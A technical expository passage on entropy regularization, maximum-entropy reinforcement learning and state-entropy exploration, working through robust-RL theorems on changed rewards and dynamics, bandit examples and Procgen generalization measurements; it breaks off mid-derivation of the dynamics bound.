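# Entropy regularization, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and exploration as aids to robust transfer

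## Policies, entropy and the tests used to measure transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Agents trained this way often do badly when something changes after training, such as when the floor is more slippery, an obstacle stands in the usual path, or the game moves to a level the agent has never played. Researchers call coping with such changes without further training a form of transfer or generalization. Several proposed remedies make the agent less predictable or more exploratory while it learns, by rewarding it for acting randomly, rewarding it for visiting many different states, or sending it to explore where it is uncertain. Whether these remedies work depends heavily on what changed and how researchers score the result.

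### A robot looking for its charger

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces the field's basic vocabulary with the example of a robot that has to reach a charging station on a grid of cells. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the charger, loses 1 for an ordinary step and loses 5 for hitting a wall. Its wheels may slip, so the command "right" moves it right with probability 0.8, up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.1. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities of such outcomes for every state and action.

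A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for predicting what comes next. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. With γ = 0.9 and no slipping, a three-step route to the charger has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a five-step detour has a return of about 3.1. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return.

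If the agent can observe the full state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it picks one fixed action in each state. To see why, let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that mixes several actions earns a weighted average of their $Q$ values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) also restates the classical result that, in this setting, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

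During training, an agent needs some randomness to try actions and learn what they do. Two reasons for keeping a policy random after training recur in the literature. First, a random policy can come with a guarantee of robustness to certain changes in the rewards or dynamics. Second, an agent with limited training may not know which environment it is in, which makes the task only partially observed from its point of view.

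### Paying for random actions

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For a policy in state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s).$$

If the robot picks each of its four directions with probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it goes right with probability 0.97 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.17. A deterministic choice has entropy 0. Unqualified, "policy entropy" means the average of this number over the states the agent visits.

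Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, adds it to the objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big].$$

The entropy coefficient α, also called the temperature, works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much reward one extra nat is worth. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the form of the optimal policy, which for a finite list of actions is a softmax:

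$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha)}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{soft}}$ counts future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. An action's probability grows exponentially with its soft value, and every action has some chance of being picked. If two actions have soft values 1 and 0, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1, 52% of the time at α = 10, and almost always at α = 0.1. As α goes to zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the ratio of value to α matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. The same coefficient, such as 0.01, can therefore produce quite different amounts of randomness in different tasks.

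Because $Q_{\text{soft}}$ includes later entropy bonuses, a MaxEnt agent will give up some reward to reach states where it can act randomly with little further loss. Simpler schemes that apply a softmax to the values at the current step don't account for these later bonuses.

Three common training methods add randomness in different places. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly shifts the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected and clips the objective so that a large shift brings no further gain. Users can add an entropy bonus to the objective, equal to a small coefficient times the policy's entropy in the states just visited. PPO uses only rewards to estimate how good an action was, so the bonus makes the policy more random in each of those states but doesn't steer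 the agent toward states where it could act randomly later. Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out when they compared objectives on simulated robots, and a recent textbook, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), notes only that it can encourage exploration.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the full MaxEnt objective. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, include entropy in the value function, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)]$, so that it propagates backwards through time as reward does. Their later version of SAC also adjusts α during training to keep average entropy near a chosen target. Epsilon-greedy exploration has no entropy term. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. A terrible action is as likely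 to be picked at random as a nearly optimal one, and the policy the agent is learning can stay deterministic.

### Paying for visiting many states

An agent can be random in every state and still spend its life in one small part of the environment. State entropy measures spread over places instead of over actions. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, start from the share of (discounted) time a policy spends in each state,

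$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

and take the entropy of that distribution, $H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s)$. It is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, describe the goal in similar terms, as uniform coverage of the state space over the long run.

A made-up example shows how much the two entropies can differ. The robot now starts at a junction where two corridors, A and B, lead to the charger. Each is ten cells long. In corridor A, the robot can cross each cell by walking or hopping, for the same reward. Corridor B has a low ceiling, so the robot can only walk there. The total reward is the same in both corridors, and there is no discounting.

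In every cell of corridor A, a MaxEnt agent can choose between walking and hopping with equal probability and no loss of reward, which earns it an entropy bonus of α ln 2. Over ten cells, this makes the value of A 10α ln 2 higher than that of B. The softmax divides this difference by α, so α cancels and the odds in favor of A are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. An agent that gets its bonus for state entropy gains nothing from hopping, because hopping leads through the same cells as walking. That agent does best by taking each corridor half the time.

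| Bonus for | Route | Policy entropy | State entropy | Success rate with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | A in 1,024 runs out of 1,025 | 0.63 | 2.40 | 0.1% |
| State entropy | A and B equally often, always walking | 0.06 | 3.03 | 50% |

(The entropies weight the junction and the corridor cells by how often the robot visits them.) A single obstacle defeats only the agent with ten times the policy entropy. This result depends heavily on the low ceiling. Without it, the MaxEnt agent also splits evenly between the corridors. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) offer the same intuition for less contrived tasks in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Policy entropy typically adds jitter around one dominant route, while state entropy can spread visits over several good ones.

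State entropy is harder to optimize than policy entropy. Policy entropy in a state follows directly from the action probabilities there, whereas state entropy depends on where the agent ends up over whole runs, and making its actions more random doesn't always raise it. Suppose the robot moves left or right twice, and left-then-right ends in the same cell as right-then-left. If it chooses each direction with probability 1/2, it ends in that middle cell half the time and in each outer cell a quarter of the time. To reach the three cells equally often, it has to repeat its first move with probability 2/3, which lowers its policy entropy.

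Hazan and colleagues proved that blending two policies state by state can produce less state entropy than the two policies have on average. Their algorithm avoids this problem by keeping a mixture of separate policies and having the agent draw one for each run. To add a policy to the mixture, the algorithm estimates which states the agent has visited, rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones, and trains a new policy on that reward. This process takes many runs through the environment, which Adamczyk and Kamoski's method tries to avoid.

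### The worst case and the average case

Papers on entropy and papers on exploration both claim better transfer, but they often mean different things by it. In robust reinforcement learning the agent trains in one environment, the nominal one, and the score is its return in the worst environment from some specified collection:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \min_{m \in U} G_m(\pi).$$

Here $G_m(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in environment $m$, and the robust set $U$ is the collection of environments with altered dynamics or rewards. The score is the policy's return when an adversary sees the policy and then picks the most damaging environment in $U$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest score. The theorems about entropy concern this kind of score, so they don't cover a change that lies outside the robust set.

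Researchers who study generalization instead measure the average return over new environments of the same kind. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) explicitly separates the two problems. Policies can rank differently on the two measures. For example, a policy that scores 10 on nine levels and 0 on a tenth has a higher average than one that scores 6 on all ten (9 versus 6), but a lower worst case (0 versus 6). Evidence that a method improves one measure is therefore weak evidence that it improves the other.

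### Contextual MDPs and Procgen

The standard model for the average case is the contextual MDP, a family of related tasks. Each state has two parts, $s = (c, s')$. The context $c$ stays fixed for a whole episode and determines which task the agent faces, while $s'$ changes from step to step. The agent trains on a sample of contexts and is then tested on others. In a video game with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that generates the level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains the definition with this example, using the Procgen benchmark.

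*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games built at OpenAI. In CoinRun the player runs and jumps past enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. In Maze a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist the player collects colored keys to open the locks around a gem. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image at each step and chooses among 15 actions. The dynamics are deterministic, so repeating a sequence of actions in the same level always produces the same result. Levels differ in their layout, artwork and the placement or timing of objects.

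For the easy setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and for the hard setting they use 500 levels and 200 million steps. Their baseline is PPO with an entropy bonus of 0.01. The 200-level version is now the most common, and papers such as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still use it. In Cobbe and colleagues' hard-setting experiments, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on training levels.

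That difference, the generalization gap, is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels, which come from the same generator but which the agent never trained on. The survey points out that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of about zero, so a small gap is meaningless unless the returns themselves are good. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured the average return from random play on eight of the games. In Heist, his PPO agents averaged 2.88 on held-out levels, below the 3.15 average for random play, even though their gap of 1.54 looks like partial transfer.

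Keshari also found that a trained policy's score depends on whether one samples each action from the policy's distribution or always takes the most probable one, the greedy choice. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones, against 1.17 for random play. In FruitBot, greedy actions did better. His main runs lasted only 8 million steps, so these policies may have been more random than fully trained ones, and the effect may differ in size after longer training. Still, a comparison between two Procgen papers is hard to interpret if one reports scores for sampled actions and the other for greedy ones.

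Entropy figures from Procgen need careful interpretation because many of the actions are duplicates. With 15 actions, the maximum entropy is ln 15, or about 2.71 nats, but only 4 to 11 actions in each game differ in their effects. Keshari estimates that between 32% and 66% of the measured policy entropy, depending on the game, comes from choosing among actions that do the same thing.

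## A two-armed bandit and the rewards an entropy-regularized policy is protected against

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one step, in which the agent pulls one of several arms and collects a reward. Eysenbach and Levine use a bandit with rewards of 2 for arm one and 1 for arm two to illustrate the simpler of their two guarantees, which covers changes to the reward but not to the dynamics. The agent should always pull arm one if these rewards are correct, but if they might be wrong, an adversary who knows this policy can lower the agent's return just by cutting the reward of arm one. The guarantee specifies which changes the adversary may make and how much return the agent can still count on.

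### Entropy as a charge for changing the rewards

Let $\Delta(a) = r(a) - \tilde r(a)$ be the amount the adversary takes off the reward of action $a$, so that a negative $\Delta(a)$ is a raise. Take an entropy coefficient α of 1 for now. The derivation rests on a known identity between entropy and the log-sum-exp function:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \min_{\Delta}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{\Delta(a)} - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\Big].$$

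Mathematicians call this relationship convex duality. To check it, let $q$ be the softmax of Δ, $q(a) = e^{\Delta(a)}/\sum_{a'} e^{\Delta(a')}$. The bracket then exceeds the entropy by $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi$ and $q$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only if they are equal. So the bracket is never less than the entropy, and equals it when $q = \pi$, that is, when $\Delta(a)$ equals $\log \pi(a)$ plus any constant.

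Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \min_\Delta\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] + \log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}\Big].$$

The left side is the MaxEnt objective. The right side is the agent's expected return after an adversary has changed the rewards, plus a penalty on the adversary for the change. The penalty grows when the adversary lowers rewards and shrinks when it raises them. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy is therefore also preparing for this adversary.

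A set of permitted rewards is easier to interpret than a charge. To get one, it helps to measure entropy relative to the uniform policy, which picks each of the $A$ actions with probability $1/A$. That means subtracting $\log A$ from both sides. It has no effect on which policy is best, and it turns the sum inside the logarithm into an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \log A = \min_\Delta\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] + \log \frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}\Big].$$

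Now suppose the adversary cuts every reward by a further amount $c$. The return falls by $c$, the charge rises by $c$, and the total stays where it was. The adversary can thus shift all its changes up or down together until the charge is exactly zero, at no loss. This lets a rule replace the charge:

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

The left side of the previous equation is then the lowest return that any permitted reward can produce. The adversary can cut some rewards only if it raises others. Because the exponential grows quickly, when there are two arms the raise on one must be larger than the cut on the other, and each further cut of the same size requires a larger additional raise.

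### Three policies for the bandit

For rewards of 2 and 1, the MaxEnt policy is the softmax (0.731, 0.269). It has a return of 1.731 and an entropy of 0.582 nats, so its guaranteed return is 1.731 + 0.582 − 0.693 = 1.620, where 0.693 is log 2. The identity also gives the worst-case reward, $\tilde r(a) = r(a) - \log\pi(a) - \log 2$.

| Policy | Return under the training reward | Worst-case rewards of the two arms | Guaranteed return |
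|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (0.731, 0.269) | 1.731 | 1.620 and 1.620 | 1.620 |
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Always arm one | 2 | approaching 1.307, and unlimited | 1.307 |

Against the softmax policy, the adversary cuts arm one's reward by 0.380 and has to add 0.620 to arm two's. It can't hurt the uniform policy, since every permitted change leaves the average of the two rewards at 1.5 or more. Against an agent that always pulls arm one, it can raise arm two's reward without helping the agent, which never pulls that arm. The higher it raises arm two's reward, the closer it can get to cutting arm one's by the full 0.693.

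After the adversary's best move against the softmax policy, both arms give a reward of 1.620, so the agent is indifferent between them. No other policy has a better guarantee, because these rewards are in the permitted set and every policy gets 1.620 under them. The softmax policy and these rewards form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The softmax policy earns 0.269 less than always pulling arm one when the reward is right, but 0.313 more in the worst case.

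### Theorem 4.1 and the missing budget

Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and Levine extends this to tasks with many steps. They assume that the rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. Their theorem states that for some budget ε > 0 and every such policy,

$$\min_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big],$$

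where the robust set is

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_{a'} e^{\,r(s_t,a') - \tilde r(s_t,a')}\Big] \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The paper's integral over actions becomes a sum when the list of actions is finite. The budget applies to a whole episode, averaged over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can change rewards heavily in a few states if it changes them little in others.

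The proof applies the duality in every visited state, and the idea is sound, but the accounting in the statement is slightly off. This version uses plain entropy, without subtracting $\log A$. With a budget of zero in the bandit, the rule is $e^{\Delta(1)} + e^{\Delta(2)} \le 1$. Both terms are positive, so each has to be below 1, which means that the adversary must raise the reward of both arms. Its worst choice for the softmax policy pays 2.313 on either arm. A guaranteed return of 2.313 sounds impressive for a task whose better arm pays 2, but it only covers adversaries who hand out extra reward. The original reward isn't even in the set. (With continuous actions, a probability density can exceed 1, so there plain entropy does allow some cuts.)

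With a positive budget ε, the adversary can take the worst zero-budget reward and cut everything by a total of ε more, so the guaranteed return is reward plus entropy minus ε. The equality in the theorem therefore holds only when ε = 0, even though the theorem calls for a positive ε. In the bandit, setting ε to ln 2 gives exactly the set from the previous section, and the guaranteed return is again 2.313 − 0.693 = 1.620. Subtracting ε does not change which policy is best, because ε is the same for every policy.

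Ashlag and colleagues write out both the budget and the coefficient. For the set

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(s,a)/\alpha}\Big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} + \log A,$$

with the average taken over the states the policy visits, their guaranteed return is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))] - \log A\big) - \varepsilon.$$

Their summary of results gives the worst-case reward as $r - \alpha\log\pi - \varepsilon$, which omits a term that the return includes. The complete expression is

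$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \alpha\log A - \varepsilon.$$

Without the $\alpha \log A$ term, the bandit's worst-case rewards would again be 2.313, which doesn't match the guaranteed return of 1.620.

The choice of reference point also changes the apparent effect of increasing the entropy coefficient. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine report the "somewhat surprising" result that a higher coefficient shrinks the set of rewards against which the policy is robust. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this to the use of plain entropy. With a zero budget, an adversary who raises both arms' rewards equally has to raise each by at least α ln 2, which is 0.69 at α = 1 and 6.9 at α = 10, so the set moves away from the training reward as α grows.

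Measured from the uniform policy, the set grows with α instead. To cut arm one's reward by 0.5, the adversary has to raise arm two's by 1.05 at α = 1, but only by 0.53 at α = 10. At α = 0.5 it can't make that cut, because no reward can fall by more than α ln 2, or 0.35. But the agent can guarantee less against a larger set. The softmax policy for α = 10 is nearly uniform and guarantees only 1.51 against its set.

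### Older games and broader theorems

The connection between entropy and worst cases is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) studied a statistician who must announce a probability distribution while knowing only a few averages of the true one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the statistician gave to whatever happens. The announcement with the lowest worst-case expected penalty is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages. Ziebart's doctoral thesis (2010) extended the maximum-entropy principle to sequences of decisions, with the aim of predicting how people act. In these problems the adversary chooses the facts that a forecaster will face. Eysenbach and Levine, whose adversary chooses rewards instead, describe their reward theorem as a simple extension of the earlier work.

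Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a much more general version. Their objective can be any concave function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, subject to a mild continuity condition. Examples include reward plus policy entropy, the entropy of the states visited and, in imitation learning, closeness to an expert's behavior. Maximizing any such objective is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks a new reward, incurs a penalty that depends on the objective, and tries to make the best achievable return as low as possible. For soft actor-critic, they too measure the penalty from the uniform policy.

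They also proved that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward. They call this striking, since it means that a policy trained on a modified objective still maximizes some reward. For entropy, the result is weaker than it sounds. The worst-case reward has the form

$$\tilde r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ assigns a number to each state and $s'$ is the next state. Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only the value of the starting state. Every policy therefore earns the same return under this reward, and every policy is optimal for it. This is the bandit's indifference again, spread over many steps.

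Brekelmans and colleagues show that in each state the adversary subtracts an action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, from that action's reward, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action and $V(s)$ is the soft value of the state. (In the bandit, $V$ is 1.620 and the advantages are 0.380 and −0.620.) For single-step problems, they credit the indifference result to Ortega and Lee (2014).

Their analysis also covers policies regularized toward a reference policy other than the uniform one, and it replaces the KL divergence with a wider family of divergences. With some of these, the policy can give a bad action zero probability, and the adversary then no longer makes the agent indifferent between that action and the ones it uses.

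### Scoring trained agents on the worst-case reward

Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward theorem on four simulated continuous-control tasks from OpenAI Gym. They trained soft actor-critic with an entropy coefficient of 0.2 and compared it with SVG-0, which trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with fictitious play, which here means ordinary reinforcement learning with an adversarially chosen reward at each value update. Averaged over five training runs, soft actor-critic and SVG-0 both reached high returns on the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward.

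This test is not fully independent of the training objective. The worst-case reward in the experiment is $r - \log\pi$, and its average under the policy is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The score is therefore the MaxEnt objective, except that entropy has a weight of 1 in the score and 0.2 in training. An agent trained to maximize reward plus entropy scored higher on that sum than agents trained on other objectives. The result confirms that soft actor-critic can optimize this quantity in practice, and more successfully than fictitious play did, but the experiment didn't test how the agent would cope with reward errors from other sources.

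A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to that. It used ten bandit problems with five arms each. In each problem, the true reward could be any of five randomly drawn candidates, which did not depend on the policy's entropy. The policy's score was its return under the worst of the five.

To protect against all five candidate rewards, the authors searched for an artificial reward whose robust set contains them, then took the MaxEnt policy for that reward. This policy scored 0.91 on average, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable worst case. Choosing arms uniformly scored 0.60, and choosing the arm with the best minimum across the candidates scored 0.56.

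The method works well here, but the user has to list the possible rewards in advance and train on a reward that isn't on the list. Simply adding an entropy bonus to the most plausible reward doesn't provide that protection.

### How real reward errors compare

Eysenbach and Levine, and also Brekelmans and colleagues, suggest learned rewards as an application, such as rewards a model infers from human preferences. In one respect, the adversary is a reasonable model of the errors in learned rewards. An agent that seeks high estimated rewards will tend to find actions whose rewards are overestimated, and the adversary also lowers the reward for actions the agent favors.

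But the adversary has to compensate by raising other rewards in the same state, and most mistakes in a reward function don't include such compensation. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example of the compensation in a grid world where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, toward the pill, and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water. A designer who overvalued the pill would not usually have undervalued the water by a matching amount.

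Suppose arm one's true reward is 1.5 instead of the 2 seen in training, while arm two's is still 1. This error is outside the zero-budget set. Covering it requires a budget of 0.281, which lowers the softmax policy's guarantee to 1.339. The policy actually earns 1.366, while always pulling arm one earns 1.5. Randomness lowers the reward here because arm one is still better. If the training rewards of 2 and 1 are instead swapped between the arms, the softmax policy earns 1.27, while always pulling arm one earns 1. Randomness helps when the error changes which action is best, and usually hurts otherwise. The theorem doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

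The budget can also be a poor measure of how harmful an error is. Eysenbach and Levine give an example where the action is a number between −10 and 10, and the penalty is the squared distance between the action and a desired action. Their adversary moves the desired action and halves the penalty. Suppose the desired action moves from 0 to 1, the penalty is the whole reward, and α is 1. Together, these changes fit within a budget of zero when measured from the uniform policy.

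Moving the desired action by the same distance without halving the penalty seems like a more natural mistake, and it takes a budget of about 17.3. The guaranteed return drops to −19.7, but the MaxEnt policy's actual return is −1.5. The guarantee is loose because the exponential gives enormous weight to actions near −10, where the reward falls by up to 21, even though the agent almost never takes those actions. Halving the penalty avoids the problem because those actions are then penalized much less.

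The entropy coefficients used in practice can also be too small for the guarantee to matter. With a budget of zero, no reward can fall by more than $\alpha \log A$ in any step. For Procgen's 15 actions and the common coefficient of 0.01, this limit is 0.027 per step. A larger budget allows larger cuts, but it lowers the guarantee by the same amount for every policy, including a random one.

Entropy can still help with errors for which the theorem guarantees little. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in the corner of an empty grid, then moved the goal to a random location at test time. Agents trained with a policy-entropy bonus found it more often than agents trained without one, and a bonus for state entropy helped further. This is likely because an agent that moves randomly sometimes runs into the goal in its new location, a benefit that doesn't depend on the reward lying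 in any particular set.

In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) keep the duality but point out that the usual robust sets contain many different rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where Φ is any function of the state, changes every policy's return by the same constant, because the added terms cancel over an episode. An adversary that searches the set by trial and error can waste its updates on such changes. Liu and colleagues therefore replace each reward with a single representative of its group of equivalent rewards. For entropy, they prove an exact guarantee like the one above, with ε subtracted.

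They trained PPO agents with an entropy-regularized objective, with and without this replacement, and ran each version five times. On the unchanged reward, the replacement raised the average return from 2,905 to 3,215 for a simulated hopping robot and from 2,862 to 3,386 for a two-legged walker (Walker2d). It also helped in the other six environments. These gains come from PPO getting closer to the best policy, not from a better guarantee. The replacement shifts the entropy-regularized objective by the same constant for every policy, so in theory the best policy stays the same.

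Liu and colleagues also tested a reward error that was not derived from the entropy formula. They added random shifts to the training reward so that walking backward could be rewarded, and then scored the agents on the original reward, which favors walking forward. Returns fell only moderately for the hopping robot and a simulated humanoid. For Walker2d, at a shift size of 3, the ordinary entropy-regularized agent averaged −260 and the agent with the replacement averaged −188. Both had essentially failed, since they score around 3,000 on this task when the training reward is correct.

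## The 2022 theorem on changed dynamics and the robot simulations that tested it

Haarnoja and colleagues used soft actor-critic to teach the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts. Without further learning, it could also walk on a slope, wooden blocks and steps, none of which it had met in training. They attributed this to entropy maximization. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same kind of test and gives the same explanation. Neither paper proves the connection, and the terrain test can't settle it because a robot trained without the entropy bonus might have crossed the same blocks.

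Eysenbach and Levine set out to supply the missing proof. They published their result on changed dynamics, Theorem 4.2, at the 2022 ICLR conference, in the same paper as their theorem on changed rewards.

### The guarantee and its unusual reward

The theorem concerns episodes of $T$ steps and an entropy coefficient of 1. It assumes that every reward $r(s,a)$ is positive and that the entropy of the next state, $\mathcal{H}[s'|s,a]$, is finite for every state and action. The agent doesn't train on $r$. It trains on a "pessimistic" reward,

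$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s'|s,a].$$

Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the MaxEnt objective for policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$ and reward $r$. For some budget ε larger than the policy's entropy, the theorem gives

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)} J(\pi;\tilde p, r) \;\ge\; T\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\big).$$

The robust set $\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)$ contains the altered dynamics $\tilde p$ that satisfy

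$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a')}\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

with integrals in place of the inner sums if states and actions are continuous. The ratio is large where the adversary makes a likely outcome unlikely. As in the reward theorem, the budget covers a whole episode. A corollary gives the same lower bound for the ordinary return when the adversary changes rewards and dynamics together.

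The guarantee applies to $r$, but the agent maximizes $\bar r$ plus policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine stress that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Quite different behavior can score best under the two rewards. Suppose $r$ is 2 at every step for one policy, and either 8 or 0.1 with equal probability for another. The second policy has the higher average, 4.05, but its average logarithm is −0.11, compared with 0.69 for the first, so the steady policy scores higher under the pessimistic reward $\bar r$.

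The entropy of the next state can matter even more. If a robot's wheels slip as in the charger example, the next state has an entropy of 0.64 nats. In a ten-step episode, moving from a dry floor to this slippery one raises $\bar r$ as much as multiplying that step's reward by about 600. The reasoning is that an adversary has less to exploit where outcomes are already random. But a designer who wanted a robot to reach its charger would be unlikely to choose this reward. Computing it also requires a good model of the dynamics.

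If the noise is the same everywhere, its entropy is a constant, and the agent can use $\frac{1}{T}\log r$ alone as its reward. The factor $1/T$ gives policy entropy a large weight. For a 100-step episode, the objective ranks policies exactly as MaxEnt RL on $\log r$ would with an entropy coefficient of 100. Similar bounds exist for smaller coefficients, but they apply to different robust sets.

### Turning changed dynamics into changed rewards

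The proof starts from the logarithm of the return under the altered dynamics. Let $R=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. An average over episodes from $\tilde p$ equals a weighted average over episodes from $p$, in which an episode that is twice as likely under $\tilde p$ counts twice:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R] = \log\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[R\prod_t\frac{\tilde p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

These are importance weights. Next comes Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. (For the numbers 1 and 9, it is 1.61 against 1.10.) With $\Delta = \log p - \log\tilde p$, this gives

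$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R] \ge \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log R - \sum_t\Delta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Applying the inequality again, to the average reward within an episode, replaces $\log R$ with $\log T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\log r(s_t,a_t)$. The adversary now subtracts Δ from a reward while the agent moves through the original environment, so the duality between entropy and log-sum-exp used to prove the reward theorem also applies to Δ. Here it applies to the action and the next state jointly. Their joint entropy is the policy's entropy, which is the MaxEnt bonus, plus the entropy of the next state, which is the extra term in $\bar r$.

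The policy's entropy appears in the guarantee because of how the theorem measures a change in the dynamics. After the first use of Jensen's inequality, the expected sum of the Δ terms is the KL divergence between the episodes that the agent would see under $p$ and under $\tilde p$. If the theorem limited the adversary by that divergence, the proof could stop there. The resulting guarantee would not contain policy entropy and would hold equally well for a deterministic policy.

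The theorem's budget instead counts changes to every action in a visited state, including those the agent is unlikely to take. An adversary can use the budget on the one action a predictable agent will take, but has to spoil several actions to hurt a random agent. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the KL sets common in robust control, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust over those.

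### The budget and the original dynamics

The proof has the same accounting problem as the reward theorem. It replaces the limit ε with a charge on the adversary, but leaves out the constant −ε that should come with the replacement. The bound that follows from the steps above is

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R] \ge T\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)-\varepsilon\big).$$

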